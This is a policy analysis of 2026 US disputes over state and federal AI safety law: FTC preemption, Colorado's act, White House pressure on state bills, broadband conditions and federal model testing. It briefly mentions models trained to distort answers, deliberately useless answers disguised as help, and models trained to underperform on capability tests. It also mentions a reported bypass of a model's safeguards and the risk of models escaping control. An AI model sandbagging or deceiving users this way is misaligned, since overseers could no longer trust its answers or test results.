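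The FTC's proposed statement resembles the FDA's introduction more than the airbag rule. The FTC invited comments, so it avoids one of the faults the Court found in *Wyeth*. It also has clear authority over deceptive business practices, which puts it in a better position than the FCC. But the FTC Act bans deception in general terms and contains no specific requirements for AI. For that reason, *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) argues that the agency would have to write a formal rule before it could preempt state authority over AI.

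### The FTC's theory, step by step

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A law firm's summary on Mondaq, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, and Arnold & Porter's analysis describe the same argument.

1. AI companies promise accuracy. By marketing their systems as tools for solving problems, they lead customers to expect the best answer the technology allows.
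2. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal deceives those customers, and Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deception.
3. The company's motive makes no difference, so steering a system in order to comply with state law is still deceptive.
4. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with the FTC Act, and federal law impliedly preempts it to the extent of the conflict.

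To support the first step, the FTC cites one developer's finding that consumers accept AI answers without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. This is decent evidence that people rely on the answers, but weaker evidence of what companies have promised them. Many AI products carry a notice that they can make mistakes. The FTC accepts that hallucinations, which are false answers caused by a model's technical limits, are not deceptive in themselves, although a company could still mislead customers about how often they happen.

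The second step is easiest to accept in extreme cases. The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct what the company sees as historical injustices. Most real choices are harder to classify. Developers routinely train models to balance accuracy against politeness, safety and other goals. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems and what "accurate" means. Deliberate distortion would also be hard to prove. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and the FTC has no test for telling deliberate distortion from an honest mistake, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*.

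The FTC applies the third step to Colorado's original AI Act, which required companies to avoid outputs that might have a disparate impact, meaning they disadvantage a group, even unintentionally. Suppose a developer adjusts a hiring tool so that it rejects fewer qualified applicants from one ethnic group. An employer who expected the tool to rank applicants only by predicted performance might be misled, and under the FTC's theory the developer could not use Colorado law as a defense.

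The fourth step is the weakest, because a company can avoid deceiving anyone by telling customers what it has done. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the FTC would not accept a line in the terms of service, and would require a more prominent and more persistent notice the further the system departs from what users expect. Companies can still meet that standard. The developer in the example could display a clear notice that its rankings take account of anti-discrimination law. It would then be obeying both Colorado and the FTC, much as Wyeth could have obeyed both Vermont and the FDA by strengthening its label.

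Sayyed (2026) argues in comments published by the technology policy think tank TechFreedom that the FTC undermines its own preemption analysis by accepting disclosure as a cure. A true conflict would require a state law that forced a company to alter its answers and also forbade it from disclosing the change. The International Center for Law & Economics, another think tank, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also comply with the FTC Act.

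The FTC could reply that such laws are an obstacle to the purpose of the FTC Act. Arnold & Porter suggest that it might argue that laws like Colorado's push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, which makes deception more likely. The International Center for Law & Economics considers this argument even less applicable than the claim of impossibility, because state AI laws do not necessarily frustrate the act's purposes. The act's history supports that view. In a March letter, TechFreedom (2026) quoted a 1991 finding by a federal court in Texas that the act had "long enjoyed a cooperative relationship with state laws" and that the FTC had itself encouraged states to pass laws against deceptive practices.

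### Whether the theory reaches safety frameworks

The FTC's theory mostly doesn't apply to the frontier safety laws, because a developer can publish a safety framework, report a stolen model or hire an auditor without changing its models' outputs. Publishing a framework might help a developer satisfy the FTC, since the developer would be telling the public about goals other than accuracy that it has built into its models.

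The connection is closer where a framework leads a developer to restrict its model. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so if the framework promises that a model will refuse certain requests, state law in effect requires those refusals. The FTC's proposal partly deals with this. It does not prohibit companies from blocking content that the First Amendment clearly leaves unprotected, such as child sexual abuse material, or from imposing limits to prevent cyberattacks, according to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026). Cyberattacks are one of the catastrophic risks covered by the state laws, so many of developers' safeguards against them should be safe from an FTC complaint.

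Biological and chemical weapons are a less certain case. Much of the relevant science is lawful to publish, so a developer that restricts answers about it may not fall within either of those examples. It could still rely on disclosure, since a model that openly refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible misleads nobody. A deliberately useless answer presented as real help is harder to defend under the FTC's theory. Some developers might prefer that approach for dangerous requests, because an attacker who sees an open refusal knows to try another wording. Even then, the FTC's complaint would be about the developer's choice of safeguard, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. The developer could comply with SB 53 by using open refusals instead.

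State discrimination laws are much more exposed. According to the same Mondaq article, the FTC's position could also conflict with California's employment discrimination rules and the Illinois Human Rights Act, which makes employers liable for discriminatory AI outputs. Under this theory, California and Illinois could therefore lose some protection against biased hiring software but keep their frontier safety laws.

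### Objections and the proposal's status

Civil liberties groups say the proposal threatens free speech as well as state law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future filed a joint comment asking the FTC to withdraw it. They argue that the agency would become the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that its judgments would depend on viewpoint. They also argue that the vague wording would invite "jawboning", or informal government pressure on what companies allow their systems to say. The ACLU (2026) raises a related First Amendment objection, comparing some choices in model design to an editor's choices about what to publish. On state law, EFF, its co-signers and EPIC argue that the FTC cannot preempt laws that Congress has left alone.

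TechFreedom, which is generally skeptical of regulation, reaches a similar conclusion about speech. It argues in its comment on the proposal that a developer speaks through its AI system's answers and that only some of this speech is commercial (TechFreedom, 2026). It accepts that the FTC could act against a system that recommends products because of a hidden financial interest, as the agency has long done with undisclosed advertising in search results, but it distinguishes this from answers about history or politics. The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading claims in the sale of a product, which the First Amendment does not protect.

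Critics of the FTC's preemption argument disagree about AI regulation. TechFreedom and the International Center for Law & Economics are less enthusiastic about state AI rules than the advocacy groups are, but both doubt the FTC's legal argument. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, goes further, finding no meaningful case for implied preemption in the FTC's statement. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a comment with 20 other attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, who are the main enforcers of the frontier safety laws.

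The comment period closed on July 31, and on November 29 Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed. Finalizing it would change little in law, since the FTC can already sue a company for deception under the existing statute. If the company argued that state law had required its conduct, a judge would have to decide whether the state and federal laws conflict.

TechFreedom warned in a March letter that, even without such a ruling, states might accept the FTC's position and stop enforcing their laws. To argue against this approach, it quoted FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who thinks agencies go too far when they try to announce "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". Such a statement would leave states and companies without the procedural protections that come with a real rule.

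### What happened in Colorado

Colorado is the only state where a federal challenge preceded the replacement of a major AI law. The state's 2024 act targeted "algorithmic discrimination", which Westword, a Denver newspaper, describes as AI output that might lead to decisions against people on jobs, loans or healthcare because of traits such as race. The act did not address catastrophic risk. xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department joined the challenge in April 2026 without waiting for the Commerce Department to name the law as onerous, and the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day.

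No court ruled on whether the act was lawful. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes as narrower and focused on consequential automated decisions. The new law relies more on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it drops many important safety and testing requirements, as Broadband Breakfast reports. Colorado therefore ended up with weaker duties after the federal government stepped in, but its own legislature made the change.

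When Polis signed the original act in 2024, he warned that it could hamper innovation, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start date from February to June 2026. Both events came before Trump's order, so Colorado might have rewritten the law in 2026 even without a lawsuit. But the prospect of defending it against both xAI and the Justice Department probably made legislators less willing to keep it.

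The rewrite also did not end the dispute with the federal government. Seven weeks after Polis signed it, the FTC still used Colorado's AI Act as its example of a state law that appears to coerce companies into altering their models' outputs. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency objects that the revised law may still make AI companies liable when customers use their products in ways that discriminate. A state that scales back its law to avoid a federal challenge may therefore still face uncertainty.

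The Colorado case is a poor guide to how a court would rule on SB 53, because it produced no precedent and the federal complaint about altered answers does not apply to SB 53. It is more relevant as an example of how a lawsuit can contribute to a political retreat before a judge decides the case.

### Challenges under the Constitution

The Justice Department can challenge a state law without an agency rule by arguing that the law violates the Constitution. Trump suggested one such argument in the order when he complained that state laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this the dormant commerce clause.

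In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made these claims harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, wherever the farm was. Producers argued that the law effectively controlled farming in other states, because California imports nearly all its pork. The Court refused to strike the law down on that basis, stressing that it treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike. The Court also declined to adopt a near-automatic ban on state laws with large effects outside the state.

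SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law. It is hard to portray as protection for local business, because it applies the same duties to developers inside and outside California and many of the companies that bear its costs are based in the state. Challengers could still argue that its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, and they have some room to do so because the justices in *Ross* were divided over how courts should weigh the two. But the burden would have to be substantial, and a duty to publish documents that most leading developers already write is unlikely to qualify. A state law that made every developer redesign its models would be more vulnerable.

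The First Amendment is probably a greater danger to the frontier safety laws, since it also limits a state's power to make companies speak. But in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the requirement is not unduly burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law compels a company to express opinions.

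California has already lost part of one such dispute. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers the state found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court reasoned that the requirement forced companies to reveal their opinions on politically contested subjects. A developer challenging SB 53 could argue that its judgment about whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is also an opinion on a controversial matter.

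California would have a reasonable answer, because much of what SB 53 requires is factual, such as which tests a developer runs and how it protects its models' weights from theft. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon is also more a technical question than a political one. The state could also point out that xAI's brief, general framework satisfies the law, so the law does not force developers to say much. This second argument would help New York less, because its law requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

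The speech argument can also work against the FTC. Jung argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's independent choices about model design from both state and federal regulation. If courts agree, they would restrict both laws that dictate a model's answers and the FTC's ability to punish a developer for answers the agency considers ideologically distorted.

A successful First Amendment challenge might remove only part of a frontier safety law. Requiring confidential incident reports to a state office raises fewer speech concerns than requiring public statements about risk, and the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers doesn't require developers to say anything. A judge could therefore block the duty to publish a framework and leave the incident reporting and whistleblower provisions in force. That would still be a serious loss for California, because the duty to follow a published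 framework would do little if developers no longer had to publish one.

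## Have federal officials discouraged states from passing safety laws?

Federal officials discouraged legislators in several states from passing AI bills during the 2026 sessions, and in Tennessee they persuaded a senator to cut back a frontier safety bill. They used phone calls, a one-sentence memo and a threat to broadband money, none of which legally prevents a legislature from passing a bill. Most of the affected bills concerned chatbots, deepfakes or liability. Only three, in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, resembled the frontier safety laws of California and New York.

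Bills often fail for ordinary reasons, so a bill's failure after a call from the White House doesn't prove much. The evidence of discouragement is strong when people involved in a bill have publicly attributed the outcome to federal pressure. It is weak when it rests on timing or anonymous sources, or when another explanation fits just as well.

### Utah

In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, introduced HB 286, which would have given the conservative state rules much like California's SB 53. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), covered the same developers as SB 53 and used the same threshold for a catastrophe.

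Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan, summarize their risk assessments before releasing a model, and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They would have faced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the bill tracker run by Better Utah, an advocacy group. Employees who suffered retaliation for raising safety concerns could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay. Fiefia's bill also went beyond SB 53 by requiring child protection plans for chatbots that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users.

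The order of events matters, because some news reports have it wrong.

- January 27: a House committee recommends the bill with eight votes in favor, none against and two members not voting, as the Utah House of Representatives (2026) recorded.
- About February 1: White House officials start urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward, according to an anonymous source in Axios' *Scoop* on the Utah bill.
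- February 5: the House "circles" the bill, which means setting it aside without a vote. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) gives the date.
- February 12: the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs issues a memo against the bill.
- March 3: the House sends the bill back to its Rules Committee.
- March 6: the session ends without a final vote.

In a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House said the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". The memo included no legal argument or suggested amendment. According to Axios's source, a White House official said nothing Fiefia could do would make the official happy.

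UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that Republican Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to circle the bill days after the memo. The legislative record shows that the House circled it a week before the memo, so the memo can't have caused the first delay. The private conversations might have, since they began at about the same time, but Snider has given no public explanation that settles the question. A circled bill can return to the floor, though, and the House still had a month to vote on this one.

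The participants give somewhat different accounts of why the bill failed. Melissa McKay, policy director of a Utah child safety group that supported it, blamed the memo, which she said had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about states writing national security matters into their own codes, and that the House would keep studying the bill. Michael McKell, the Senate sponsor, also said the White House had raised national security concerns, but didn't explain them when a reporter asked. Fiefia told KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) that he saw the memo as the start of a dialogue, not an attempt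 to shut the bill down.

Utah is a strong case of discouragement because the speaker, who controlled much of the House's business, publicly cited the administration's concerns when he explained why HB 286 needed more study. It is less certain that the bill would have become law without those concerns. Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, had Schultz's support and passed the House 68 to 1, but it failed in the Senate on March 5, according to Better Utah. HB 286 might have failed too. The White House also did not stop all AI legislation in Utah. The governor signed another AI bill, HB 276, on March 24, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026).

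### Florida

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, also a Republican, wanted an "AI Bill of Rights" focused mainly on children and consumers. It would have required companion chatbots to get a parent's consent before talking to a minor, and companies that broke the rules could have faced $50,000 fines, according to WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026). In February, White House officials contacted state House Speaker Daniel Perez and his staff about opposing the bill, sources told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

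The Florida Senate passed the bill in early March, but Perez refused to bring it to the House floor. DeSantis tried again in a special session, and the Senate president promised an identical bill for it. On the session's first day, April 28, Perez announced that the House would not take it up.

This is weak evidence that the White House changed the result. A source close to the House leadership told The Daily Signal that Perez had opposed the bill before hearing from Washington. He also had a long-running feud with DeSantis. WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026) reports that he rejected the AI bill at the same time as the governor's proposal to end vaccine mandates for children, which has nothing to do with federal AI policy.

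The December 2025 order may still have mattered more than the phone calls. Perez cited it, along with proposed federal legislation, when he argued that states shouldn't write 50 different AI policies. The order could have persuaded him or given him a respectable reason for something he already wanted to do.

### Tennessee, Nebraska and other Republican-led states

Tennessee is the clearest example of officials getting a frontier safety bill rewritten. Senator Ken Yager's SB 2171 originally resembled the California and New York laws and would have prohibited developers from making misleading statements about major safety risks. On April 7 Yager told a committee that the White House had called that morning and that he was amending the bill at its suggestion. The new version covered only chatbots. Axios' *Scoop* on the Republican states reports that Yager said it "does not regulate an entity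 simply because they are a frontier developer".

The evidence is strong because Yager said publicly, on the same day, that the change came from the White House. He may still have been glad to narrow the bill, since a bill about children and chatbots is easier to pass than one about catastrophic risk.

Nebraska's LB 1083 changed in a similar way. Senator Tanya Storer had proposed risk management and transparency duties for AI developers, but the amended bill applied narrowly to chatbots. Axios reported that White House officials had pressed Nebraska lawmakers for changes. Storer did not comment, and she might have narrowed the bill to win over colleagues or companies. The Nebraska evidence is weak on its own, but the similarity to Tennessee makes a coincidence less likely.

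Ohio provides no evidence of direct pressure. Representative Thad Claggett was overhauling a bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood, and said he would contact the White House only when it was ready. Some Republican states also passed AI laws without trouble. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Indiana's governor signed a limit on using automated systems to process health claims. The sponsor of a 2025 Texas AI law told the same outlet that he wasn't particularly worried about federal action against it. These laws are evidence that the administration tolerates narrow rules, but neither imposes duties like SB 53's, so they aren't evidence that it would tolerate a frontier safety law.

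### How the administration explains its outreach

White House officials describe the contacts as ordinary policy work. One told Axios that the administration was eager to work with partners who would help carry out the president's national AI framework. A source familiar with the matter said the bills had come up in broader conversations with states about Trump's priorities. On Florida, an official said the White House supports regulation that protects minors and that "any reporting otherwise is fatally flawed".

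The administration's science and technology office also believes that state AI laws harm technology companies, an official told The Daily Signal. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had repeatedly argued that a patchwork of state rules would be too burdensome for the industry. Presidents routinely lobby legislators, and governors and speakers are free to refuse.

The Tennessee amendment fits this account fairly well, because it kept the provisions on children and chatbots and dropped those on frontier developers. Utah's bill fits it less well. If officials had objected only to the rules on frontier developers, they could have suggested removing those and keeping the child protection plans, but they described the whole bill as unfixable. The order's exception for child safety laws did not protect the bill, since it only limits what Trump's advisers may propose to Congress. The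 law firm Mintz (2026) concludes that the administration can still oppose state measures it considers onerous, even when their sponsors present them as child safety laws.

Michael Toscano, who directs a technology program at the conservative Institute for Family Studies, suspects another motive. He argues that strong laws in Republican states would raise expectations for the national standard, so the White House wants to prevent them while it negotiates with Congress. No official has confirmed this. It would explain why the White House opposed a transparency bill in Utah, where few frontier developers are based, but a dislike of state regulation would also explain that.

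### The threat to broadband money

Trump's order also gave state legislators a financial reason to hesitate before passing AI safety laws. The federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, created in 2021, provides $42.45 billion in grants for internet connections in places without good service. The administration pushed states toward cheaper technology, and about $21 billion was left after states planned their construction projects. States had hoped to spend these "non-deployment funds" on related needs such as digital skills training.

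Trump told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, to declare states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the leftover money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Commerce was supposed to publish a list of those states in March, and NTIA's notice was due at the same time.

NTIA missed that deadline. Its chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said in March that the restriction would affect only "a handful of states" whose laws directly concern AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). That description would fit the frontier safety laws better than most of the bills legislators were worried about. In late June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that the agency had made "no final decision" on the AI condition, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds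 still on hold* (2026).

A September notice opened part of the money to homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, but left other uses to later guidance, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The next day, NTIA said more guidance wouldn't come right away, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

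So the condition apparently was never included in binding guidance, and no state appears to have lost broadband money because of an AI law by early December. But states without such laws were also waiting for money. Nebraska had received about $57 million of the $405 million initially awarded to it, and it was unclear whether the rest would arrive, according to Bamer in *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers*.

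Democrats also suspected officials of punishing states by delaying NTIA approval of their construction plans. In June, only California and Illinois were still waiting, and Representative Nanette Barragán of California asked Roth whether someone had told her to slow the state's application. Roth denied it. The AI laws don't explain the delay well, because NTIA had already approved New York's plan and Illinois had not yet enacted its frontier safety law.

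### How legislators responded to the threat

The threat affected legislators even though NTIA never carried it out. One Virginia bill is strong evidence. Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, had proposed a system for certifying trusted AI providers. He turned the bill into a study and blamed the order, telling WVTF that $1.48 billion was at stake (*Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia*, 2026).

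Hayes's estimate of the money at risk changed. In February he spoke of $300 million (WMRA, 2026), while Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) put the sum at more than $800 million. The higher figure seems to be Virginia's entire BEAD allocation, although the order threatens only the leftover part. Legislators were weighing their bills before anyone had set the size or conditions of the penalty.

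The evidence is weaker for the rest of Virginia's bills. Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* reports that Democrats shelved or killed more than a dozen of them, partly because of the broadband money. But Hayes also gave reasons unrelated to federal pressure, telling VPM News that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, according to WHRO (2026).

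In Missouri, Republican senator Joe Nicola proposed a bill to make the owners or operators of AI systems responsible for harm those systems cause. Fellow Republicans objected that the bill could cost the state $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Missouri had that much left from its $1.7 billion allocation after $800 million in construction projects.

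Nicola said he then called the White House's director of intergovernmental affairs, Alex Meyer, who told him that the bill was too broad and some of its penalties "a bit steep". Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that by April Nicola was on his eleventh draft and willing to soften the bill for developers, though he said the threat also made him want to push back harder. Some colleagues may have disliked the liability rule but cited the broadband money because it was an easier objection to make. Even so, their statements in open debate are strong evidence that the threat slowed the bill.

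Louisiana is another strong case, although the message was less direct. Representatives there said they had pulled or stopped work on four bills after Governor Jeff Landry's office told them the White House opposed the bills. Landry could have had his own reasons for passing the message on, but the legislators gave White House opposition as their reason for stopping.

These cases partly support the earlier prediction that the threat would deter smaller states more than California and New York. Illinois also enacted its frontier safety law in July while still facing the condition. But BEAD can influence even California. Lawmakers there dropped a plan to cap broadband prices for low-income households after NTIA warned that the plan could endanger the state's funding unless it exempted BEAD participants. That plan concerned broadband, so it was much more closely connected to the grant program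 than AI laws are.

### Could the government legally withhold the money?

The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to federal grants, within limits. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), it compared such grants to contracts. A state must accept the conditions knowingly, so Congress must make them clear.

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states with a minimum drinking age below 21. The Court reasoned that the condition was clear, served the general welfare, related to safe travel (a purpose of the highway program), and did not require states to violate the Constitution. It also warned that a financial inducement could become so large that it amounts to compulsion. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found that Congress had compelled states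 in this way by threatening to withhold all their Medicaid funding, which could exceed 10% of a state's budget.

The AI condition looks weakest on clarity. Congress wrote nothing about AI laws into BEAD, as Representative Doris Matsui of California pointed out to Roth, and Trump announced the condition four years after the program began. House Democrats call any such withholding an unlawful impoundment, meaning a refusal by the executive to spend money Congress has appropriated. The administration could answer that NTIA has some discretion over how states use the leftover money, but choosing between digital training and faster building permits is very different from judging a state's laws on another subject.

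The connection to broadband is also weak. A commentator in an article reposted on longform.social expected the most interesting legal question to be how NTIA would tie the condition to BEAD's purposes. Trump anticipated the problem and told the agency to explain how fragmented AI regulation undermines BEAD-funded networks. NTIA could argue that AI services use those networks, but it is hard to see how a duty to report a stolen model would make rural internet service worse.

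States would have more trouble showing compulsion. Missouri's $900 million is a one-time grant and a small fraction of the state's annual spending. A court would probably consider it much closer to the highway money in *Dole* than to Medicaid funding.

A state with a frontier safety law would therefore have a good chance of defeating the condition in court. It can't easily do so yet, because NTIA hasn't issued a notice to challenge. The delay has done the administration little harm, because without a list of onerous laws, a cautious legislator can't know whether a bill would count as one. Virginia and Missouri held their debates under this uncertainty.

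### The reaction from state legislators

The outreach angered many Republicans. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump asking him to stop officials from pressuring states to abandon AI bills, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. They praised his support for American leadership in AI but called attempts to freeze state policymaking a threat to states' rights. The White House contacted Tennessee's Yager about his bill a month later, so the letter doesn't seem to have changed its approach.

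On June 16, a larger group of 203 legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the three-year freeze on state laws proposed in the draft Great American AI Act. They warned that technology companies would use such a provision to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Both letters show that state legislators kept speaking out despite the pressure. The letters are weaker evidence about whether the pressure changed votes, because signing a letter is much less risky than passing a bill that could lose a state its broadband money.

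After defying the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the June 23 Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he won the seat in November. Voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI, but his win is evidence that a legislator can oppose the White House on this subject and still win a primary. After HB 286 failed, Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he expected the debate to continue in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill.

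## What federal safety oversight exists now?

If the state safety laws lapsed today, no federal rule would require a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, report a critical safety incident or hire an auditor. Federal officials test advanced models before release, sometimes with the safeguards removed, which none of the three state laws provides for. But developers take part voluntarily, and the government publishes very little about what it finds. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to impose a binding restriction on one developer's newest models, then lifted it 18 days later.

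| Measure in 2026 | Binding on developers? | What developers do | What the public sees | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | No | Give the Commerce Department early access to models | Little, since CAISI stopped publishing its reports | No legal penalty for staying out |
| Reviews under the June order | No | Give officials access for up to 30 days before early release | No duty to publish anything | No legal penalty |
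| Export-control directive to Anthropic | Yes, from June 12 to June 30 | Get a license before giving any foreign national access | Commerce did not publish the directive when it issued it | Civil or criminal penalties |
| September accord | No | Run internal controls, use an outside auditor, report to the board | No duty to publish anything | No legal penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | Nothing | A report is due around February 2027 | Not applicable |
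| Justice Department task force | Only through existing laws | Obey those laws | Charges and lawsuits | Prosecution or a lawsuit |

### Testing by CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, but its main work stayed much the same. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The administration has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

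All five major American developers have testing agreements with CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements dating from 2024. When CAISI announced the new agreements, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or missing safeguards, so evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. State attorneys general cannot get comparable information from the safety frameworks that developers publish.

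CAISI has little power to act on what it learns. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so if a test goes badly, the center can tell the developer and other officials, but it can't delay the release. No statute establishes the center, so a future commerce secretary could close it or change its purpose.

CAISI is also short of money and leadership. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the administration hired a director, Collin Burns, and pushed him out within days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute is now filling in.

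By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the center to soften its findings to suit the industry. Outsiders would struggle to detect that without published reports. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the center more money.

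### The June order on voluntary review

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It creates a second route for testing models before release, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military and intelligence networks. The process has four steps.

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
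2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure, such as utilities.

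The order's binding instructions are for federal agencies. Trump specified that the section on reviews does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for new models. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the framework relies on incentives to participate and does not require government approval for public release. The order therefore does not prevent a developer that declines a review from releasing its model.

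The review is also narrower than the state laws because it measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's testing covers some of that gap. Neither program requires developers to plan for a model escaping their control, whereas the state laws require large developers to address this in their frameworks.

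Officials finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline and briefed companies three days later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen it as of the morning of the briefing, and notes that companies left out of the meeting would have trouble deciding whether to join. More than a month later, the document was still confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the test results or disclose which companies took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

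Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. But these risks don't justify hiding the terms of participation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also points out that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes having federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. It also calls for public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

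### The export-control order against Anthropic

On June 2, Trump signed an order that ruled out using the new reviews as a licensing system. On June 12, his commerce secretary, Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it, under a different law, to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

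According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company reportedly prompted the export controls by telling senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. This reportedly let users access the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic answered that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

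On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he wrote again to end the requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

None of the three state safety laws lets an official take a model offline because it is too dangerous. A company that willfully defies export controls commits a federal crime, and the individuals responsible can face up to 20 years in prison. If the June letter was lawful, the federal government already has a much stronger tool than any state does.

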